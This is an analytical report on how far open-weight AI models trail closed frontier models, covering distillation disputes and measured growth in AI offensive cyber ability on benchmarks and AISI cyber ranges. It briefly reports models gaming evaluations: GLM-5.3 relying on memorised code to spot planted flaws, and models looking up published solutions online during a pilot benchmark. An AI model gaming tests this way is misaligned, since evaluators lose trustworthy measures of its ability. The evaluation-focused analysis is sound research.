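*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that the memory of consumer AI hardware grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, but the best-equipped MacBook Pro had 128 GB in May 2026, the same as two years earlier. Over those two years, the score of the best model it could run rose from 10 to 47, almost entirely because the models improved. The gain did not depend on heavy quantization, since the dense Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes only 15 GB at 4 bits.

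The improvement has continued at smaller sizes. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed K2 Horizon 7B at 263 points on a newer index of general ability. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, from April, scored 261 with five times as many parameters.

Small models store fewer facts. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge and avoidance of false answers, compared with −10 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning. Artificial Analysis says more reasoning cannot fully make up for this, because factual recall depends partly on the number of parameters. Reasoning also takes time. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the index, two and a half times as many as Google's Gemma 4 31B, and scored only three points higher.

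### Epoch's estimate for consumer cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach a single consumer graphics card. It collected the best models that fitted on one card at 4-bit precision, with a limit of 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090 period and 40 billion in the RTX 5090 period. It then fitted a straight line to these models' scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any size. Its estimate of the lag was the average distance in time between the two lines.

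| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

Qwen3 30B-A3B is a typical case. Its July 2025 version scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, so it caught up with a closed frontier model in just under eight months. About a week after that version came out, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 69.

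Epoch concluded that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year or less. But three of its four tests overlap, because one of them, the Artificial Analysis index, included the other two, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena, the most independent of the four, showed by far the longest lag. That lag seemed to be shrinking, since consumer-size models gained 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

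Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But it counted only models that fit entirely on the card at 4 bits. People who accept a slower or more heavily quantized model could run a larger one, which Epoch thinks would shorten the lag modestly.

### Does the estimate hold in 2026?

By mid-April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B, which can run on hardware that a person or small group can own, matched GPT-5 at its medium setting on the Artificial Analysis index. This was eight months after GPT-5's release. The model did not match GPT-5 at its best. On 22 April, Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, which scored four points higher than Qwen3.5 27B.

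In August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By yaroslavvb's count, GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level in early March, so Qwen 3.8 27B was at least five months behind the closed frontier, and probably not much more.

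These scores should be read with the same caution as other results from popular benchmarks. Artificial Analysis also tests the models at full precision, so a 4-bit copy on a gaming card would score slightly lower. Even at full precision, Qwen3.6 27B was far behind the leading models at the end of April. It had 46 points, while Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60.

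### Small models on private security tests

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports results from a private security benchmark. The benchmark is harder to prepare for because it is based on unpublished vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team found, including one that allowed account takeover at a major American bank. A model gets full marks only if it finds and exploits the vulnerability on its own.

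The benchmark has ten scenarios, and Lebovic ran each model once per scenario, with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. Qwen3.6 35B A3B beat the largest model of the previous generation, Qwen 3.5 397B A17B, which has 11 times as many parameters. The small models of that generation could not complete the evaluation. In some scenarios, Qwen3.6 35B A3B also beat Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model less than three months old. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the larger Qwen model scored higher, 45 to 43.

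Ten single runs are not much evidence. A model that solves a scenario half the time can look, after one attempt, as if it always solves it or never does, so a few lucky runs could change the ranking. Lebovic says that the scenarios do not represent everything a model can do and that the small Qwen is not a drop-in replacement for Opus.

Lebovic (2026) next tested DeepSeek's V4 Flash, in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*. The model is eight times as large as the small Qwen and scores four points higher on the Artificial Analysis index, but it failed to complete an exploit in any of the ten scenarios. A model's size and general score are therefore not safe guides to how well it will do at this kind of work.

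In *Beyond Fable*, security researcher Karsten Nohl tested the same small Qwen on a defensive task, reviewing source code for vulnerabilities. The model ran on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. It reported 49 problems in a financial app, where Claude Opus 4.6 reported 43, and 34 in a voting app, where Opus reported 26. These counts include some false alarms, and Nohl warns that similar counts do not mean similar ability. Claude also helped the small model by dividing the review into focused steps and writing the instructions for each, using file names and other metadata but not the code itself.

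Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey of research on language models in offensive security in which only about a quarter of the papers tested local or small models.

### Which lag matters to whom

The lag for consumer hardware can never be shorter than the lag for the best open-weight models, because the open-weight models that fit on a consumer card are among those from which the best is chosen. In practice it is longer, because small models can store less knowledge and lose some quality when quantized.

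On the Artificial Analysis index, open-weight models that fit on a consumer card are about two months behind the best open-weight models. In 2025, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months, and Epoch found a lag of 6.3 months for those that fit on a consumer card. In 2026, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the frontier at its release, and Qwen 3.8 27B was a little over five. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough. The gap between the two groups may well be larger for long tasks or tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

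The consumer lag matters most to people who need to keep everything on their own machine. Nohl's examples are organisations in finance, government and critical infrastructure that do not want to send their source code to a cloud service. The lag also matters for misuse by individuals, because a company that rents out computers can close a customer's account but cannot cut off someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

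Both lags may matter little for everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt* compared small local models with the much larger open-weight Qwen3-235B on ordinary chat requests. By August 2025, the local models' answers were at least as good 78 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent in April 2024.

A well-funded criminal group or a government can buy or rent data-centre machines and run the best open-weight model as soon as the weights are available, without waiting for small models to catch up. Even people with little money can often pay a hosting company for access, and one full run of DeepSeek's V4 Pro through Lebovic's benchmark cost less than four dollars. Defenders who prepare for capable attackers should therefore plan around the lag of the best open-weight models, which is shorter than that of small models.

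## Why do open-weight models catch up, and what could widen the gap?

Developers of open-weight models stay within months of the closed frontier with far less computing power, or compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese open-weight developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. A developer with less compute can run fewer experiments and has to train smaller models.

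Epoch points out that saving compute closes the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If one developer has ten times the other's compute and both learn to train the same model with half as much, the richer one still has ten times as much compute.

### Published methods

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, uses DeepSeek's version of sparse attention, according to documentation from the cloud company Vultr. Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts because the model uses only some of the earlier tokens when it processes each new one. DeepSeek had published the method, so Z.ai did not have to pay for the research. But OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers too, so published methods do little by themselves to close the gap.

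Closed developers publish less, but rivals still learn from each release what is possible. Epoch's example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built a system that scored 80 per cent on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, although R1 did not fully catch up. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, but its figure for o1 is speculative.

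Copying still takes time. A developer that understood a new closed model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the closed developer would use those months to move further ahead. Z.ai and MiniMax also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy what works.

### Falling compute needs

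The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as methods and data improve. This alone would let a poorer developer reach today's frontier later. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with R times less compute reaches the same level after

lag in years = log R ÷ log g.

Estimates of g vary widely. The highest is from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. One commenter converted part of its data into a fall of 16 to 26 times a year and argued that the method overstates progress, but thought 3 times a year was too low.

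| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with 10 times less compute | Lag with 30 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 37 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 15 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 10 months |

The observed lag in general ability is shorter than any of these. Between January and May 2026, it averaged four months on Epoch AI's index, or six if near-ties do not count as catching up. The formula is crude, and one reason for the mismatch may be that Epoch's tenfold figure covers all compute spending. Open-weight developers are not as far behind in training compute. The formula also assumes that the poorer developer gets no help from the richer one's models.

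### Movement of researchers

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them, and some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, a French developer that has released many open-weight models. Epoch doubts that this helps the smaller companies on balance, because people also move the other way. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

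Know-how also moves quickly between the rich companies. Epoch's author heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is right, talk among researchers helps open-weight developers, but it helps their best-funded rivals sooner.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Of the methods on Epoch's list, only distillation clearly helps the poorer developer more, because the richer one has already paid for the stronger model.

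DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using only about 4 billion tokens of training data.

| Model | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
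| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA and AIME. A developer that looked only at MATH would overestimate how much ability the small model had gained.

Epoch thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. That would shrink a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. Distillation is also unlikely to explain everything an open-weight model can do. Reasoning well in many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The developer has to build those tasks and pay for the attempts itself.

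If open-weight models owe part of their progress to narrow distillation, they should do worse on tests their developers did not have in mind. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. This is consistent with narrow distillation, but tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

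### The dispute over Kimi K3

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. He described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

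Kratsios cited information held by the US government. The public evidence is more limited. A screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude spread online, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 did so in a notable share of its answers. Text written by Claude therefore probably got into K3's training data, but it may have come from the web, which contains a lot of it.

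China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that companies in both countries distil models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translation published by Georgetown University's CSET). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers said the claim lacked evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

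Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had little time to learn from Fable 5 in particular. A few weeks might be enough to use Fable 5's outputs in post-training, but hardly enough to build a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

Z.ai faces a similar suspicion. The security company Graphistry suggested that its GLM-5.2 model might be distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when asked for comment (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)).

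Distillation may not transfer every skill equally well, which matters for cyber ability. K3 did well on general benchmarks but trailed the best American models by a wide margin in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes that distillation explains the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attack code, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit development.

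Anthropic's February accusation is consistent with this, since the skills it says Moonshot targeted include coding, tool use and computer vision, but not cyber. But according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's cyber skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If general training can produce cyber skill in Claude, a model distilled from Claude's coding answers should pick up some of it too. The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from two sets of scores, and K3 may simply have had little training on security tasks.

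### GLM-5.3 and two months of post-training

A developer can also improve a model's cyber skill without a teacher model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did", the company wrote in the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai says it kept GLM-5.2's base model. Both models have 753 billion parameters, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

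Z.ai reports on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The benchmark gives credit for each stage a model reaches between a known flaw and a full exploit, so 54.4 per cent does not mean that GLM-5.3 completed more than half of the exploits. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities, rose much less, from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent.

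Z.ai deliberately added training data and practice environments that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company had not aimed for such a large improvement in building exploits, and it calls the new cyber ability "emergent". Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, expects open-weight models to stay close behind in coding because developers can use public code and rewards that a computer can verify. Much security work can also be checked automatically, so a model can practise it at scale without examples from a stronger model.

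Some of the reported 30-point rise may come from a change in testing. Z.ai says it ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but doesn't say how GLM-5.2 was run. Its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those from UK AISI and CAISI to the decimal, which suggests that it took them from other testers. If so, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were tested in different harnesses.

Independent tests nevertheless support a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In its September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

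Anthropic, a competitor with a commercial interest in the result, also tested GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, close to Mythos Preview's 56. GLM-5.2 had produced none on the benchmark's 41 tasks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. This second result is weak evidence by itself, because if the two models were equally good, all four successes would still come from GLM-5.3 about one time in 16.

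The gain in finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparison, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. In its separate tests of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

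Z.ai does not claim to have caught up completely. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* notes that Z.ai's own comparison gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench, and Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. But the case makes it less likely that blocking distillation would keep cyber skill out of open-weight models. It also means that a base model tested in June can support much more cyber ability by August, without a new base-model release that would prompt testers to look again.

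### What could widen the gap

Closed developers could pull ahead by buying compute faster than everyone else. American companies are building data centres that will each hold millions of AI chips, while export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. In the table above, having 30 times less compute instead of 10 times less adds about three months to the lag, even if compute needs fall 60-fold a year. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though smuggled chips and rented cloud computers would weaken the effect of the controls.

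AI could add to closed developers' advantage, because they can run more copies of better models to speed up their research. In April 2026, Epoch considered this effect at most noticeable, but expected it to grow within a few years.

Closed developers can also restrict access to their models, and a company without access to a model cannot distil it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and more than 40 others, so that they could fix flaws in their software first. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason for the restricted release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models in April, and in June the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens. These restrictions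 do not stop a developer from training a model on its own security tasks, as Z.ai did.

The gap would also widen if the best open-weight developers stopped publishing weights. Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since mid-2024 while publishing many smaller ones. By spring 2026, Meta, which once argued that open release was the way forward, was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow eventually. Baidu became more open after the success of DeepSeek R1 and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing but planned to release them after only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

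### What a lag against public models leaves out

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with publicly released models and estimated that it was eight months behind. When closed developers withhold their best models, this kind of comparison can understate the lag or show none.

Suppose a closed developer releases a model that scores 100 points in January. In March it finishes another that scores 120, but gives it only to selected customers. In June an open-weight model reaches 100. The lag is five months whether or not testers know about the restricted model, but the restricted model puts the open-weight model 20 points behind the best model instead of level with it. In September another open-weight model reaches 110. It leads the public models but is six months behind the restricted one.

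For defenders, the actual lead time depends on who has access. The organisations that received Mythos Preview in April had about four months before Z.ai announced a model that produced a similar number of complete exploits in Anthropic's test. They used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Other defenders could install the resulting fixes, but could not use the model to search their own code during those months.

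## How fast is the cyber ability of the best closed models rising?

How much a six-month lag matters depends on how much closed models improve in six months. Researchers usually measure this pace by the doubling time, which is how long the best models take to double their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long the tasks it can complete would take a human.

### From human working times to a doubling time

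To calculate a cyber time horizon, researchers need to know how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

Next, researchers run each model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. METR, which developed the method for software engineering, uses an S-shaped curve like the one behind CAISI's ability scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's work, describes the method as item response theory with human time added. If a task takes a human a time t, the probability that the model completes it is

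p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve. The odds of success are (h/t)^k, and an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 per cent horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k). In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon would be 64 minutes if k were 1, and more than four hours if k were 0.5. An 80 per cent horizon therefore can't be compared with another team's 50 per cent horizon.

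Finally, researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential trend:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/D)

where D is the doubling time. At a doubling time of eight months, a horizon of 16 minutes grows to 64 minutes in 16 months. At 4.7 months, it gets there in a little over nine.

If every estimate of how long a task takes a human expert is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time is wrong only if the proportional error differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the best models appear to progress from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour tasks, which is 5.9 doublings. If the long tasks really take an expert five hours, the true progress is 4.9 doublings, and the doubling time is about a fifth longer than it appeared.

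The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one where the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, which assumes the model has the same risk of failing in every minute of the work. On a set of maths and programming problems, the two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons. The paper still treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on whose times count as the human baseline and which tasks the benchmark contains.

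### AISI's doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, at both 50 and 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80 per cent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

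AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but it doesn't give a start date for the November trend. A trend that includes slower early years would have a longer doubling time even if the pace hadn't changed recently.

AISI checked whether the February figure depended on any single model by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the trend. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which is reassuring because the trend relies on only a few models. But every fit uses the same tasks and human times, so the check can't detect errors in either. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A larger set of long tasks could move the estimates in either direction.

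METR's software tasks, which METR chose and timed independently, provide a partial check. AISI calculated that the 80 per cent horizon on those tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Software engineering is broader than cyber work, but the two share many skills.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not say by how much. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80 per cent, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest of these takes a human about 12 hours. Results like these fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 200, so AISI's margins of error for the two models extend far upwards.

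AISI can still calculate a horizon partly because it caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate one.

AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a one-off jump or a new, faster trend. Both came out in the same month, so we can use them to show that the frontier moved, but not to measure how fast it moved afterwards.

Models' success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks also rose quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of these tasks. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens.

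### The Lyptus study and the effect of a larger budget

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, made a separate estimate in *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, using 291 tasks and working with ten professional security experts. The 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Clark (2026) cited the study in *Import AI 452* as a sign that dangerous abilities improve along with useful ones.

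The study's chart starts with GPT-2, which had a horizon of about 30 seconds. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert roughly three hours. Both were above the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, according to 4o4-ai, a site that summarised Clark's newsletter. Lyptus also estimated that open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months, coincidentally the same as the recent doubling time.

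Lyptus then gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, and its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is 1.8 doublings. The model itself was unchanged. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the best models would take ten months to improve that much.

The token budget affects the trend as well as the level. A larger budget would leave the doubling time unchanged only if it multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, and AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. An older model may get stuck early and waste the rest of its budget, while a newer one can keep making progress. A fixed budget would then hold back the newest models most and make the trend look slower than it is. Lyptus also thinks its figures understate the pace, but the result of a larger budget for one model isn't enough to calculate a corrected doubling time.

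### Why three hours can't be compared with six minutes

Lyptus grew out of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a mid-2025 pilot study by Sean Peters, a software engineer who later helped found the group. In the pilot, the best models had a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes, and that horizon was doubling about every five months.

If both levels were right, the horizon would have grown about 32-fold between June 2025 and February 2026, doubling every seven weeks. That is much faster than either study's own trend. At the pilot's pace, the horizon would have grown from six minutes to about 18. Lyptus reported a level some ten times higher, so most of the rise probably comes from changes in how the researchers measured it.

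Human times are one likely cause. For most tasks in the pilot, Peters estimated the times himself with help from AI, and he says he relied on that help more as the tasks became harder. Only the 40 tasks from CyBench, a set of challenges from international competitions, had recorded times, and those were "first blood" times, meaning how long the first team took to solve each challenge. Elite teams are faster than ordinary professionals, and their members can work in parallel, so a model that solved a challenge that would take a professional six hours might get credit for only one. Peters suspected that these short times explained much of the difference between his six minutes and the roughly 60 that METR had found in software engineering.

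Peters also paid for the pilot himself and allowed each model only one attempt per challenge, with 15 or 25 tool calls. These limits made the results noisy. For example, the small o4-mini did slightly better than OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Peters found no error in the logs that would explain it.

The tasks also changed after the pilot, whose long tasks were all capture-the-flag challenges. In a later update, Peters announced that the follow-up study would add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real vulnerabilities in real software. It would also run each model three to five times per task and pay a security professional to estimate the human times.

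The pilot and the Lyptus study agree much better on the doubling time, at about 5 and 5.7 months. This would happen if the pilot's human times and budgets lowered all its horizons by a similar factor. Contamination might still have affected the pilot's trend, because many of its tasks were public and newer models had more chance to see the solutions in training. Peters also caught models looking up published solutions online, until he restricted their network access.

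| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months (4.1 to 5.0) | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
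| AISI, from METR's software tasks | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The three estimates that start in 2024 range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, despite using different tasks and success rates. Five months is a fair summary for the period up to early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The pilot's similar figure covers a longer period and should count for less. Lyptus found a much slower pace over almost the same years, with better human times.

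Developers' own results from late 2025 also show fast progress, though they can't be converted into a doubling time. According to Peters, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of the company's internal capture-the-flag benchmark in August, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 per cent in November. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82 per cent of a subset of CyBench at the first attempt.

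### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber ranges could measure higher ability than its narrow tasks could. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the 32 steps of one range, "The Last Ones", compared with 12 hours for the longest narrow task.

AISI ran seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the 32-step range. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Each new generation did better than the last on the same token budget. The best single run reached 22 steps.

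Here too, raising the token budget from ten million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps. Further steps therefore quickly become expensive, but buying them requires no technical skill.

Until April 2026, no model had completed the whole range.

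| Closed model | When | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 (release) | 1.7 steps on average with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (release) | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 (test) | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 (test) | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | By May 2026 (test) | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |

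In ten attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time, so these results alone don't establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the earlier one. But the newer version also completed the seven-step "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed. Together, the results make a real improvement likely.

A range with a planned route and no defenders is also useful as a test for only a limited time. By July, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones" once, and AISI was already building harder ranges.

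### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, which it spent five months building with the American security company SpecterOps. The range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers chose not to plant a route for an attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

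Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, with protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research area and gave them no hints or initial login details.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, from September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested between 10 and 13 November, succeeded in all 12 runs.

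| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* takes these times from AISI's technical report. They measure how long the models ran, not how long a person would need, so they don't belong on the time-horizon scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million AISI allowed on earlier ranges. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

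AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout the year, but that progress still exceeded them.

AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the systems, design experiments to test those hypotheses and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. Zero Energy has no planted route, so the models had to work one out, whereas in "The Last Ones" a model could succeed by finding weaknesses that the designers had put there.

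### How much the Zero Energy result can support

The most serious problem with the test was a mistake in the network's set-up that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI calls this "assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models can do once they can reach a company's internal network, but is little evidence of whether they could get that far from outside. "The Last Ones" has the same limit by design. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, in which case the mistake alone did not make the range easy.

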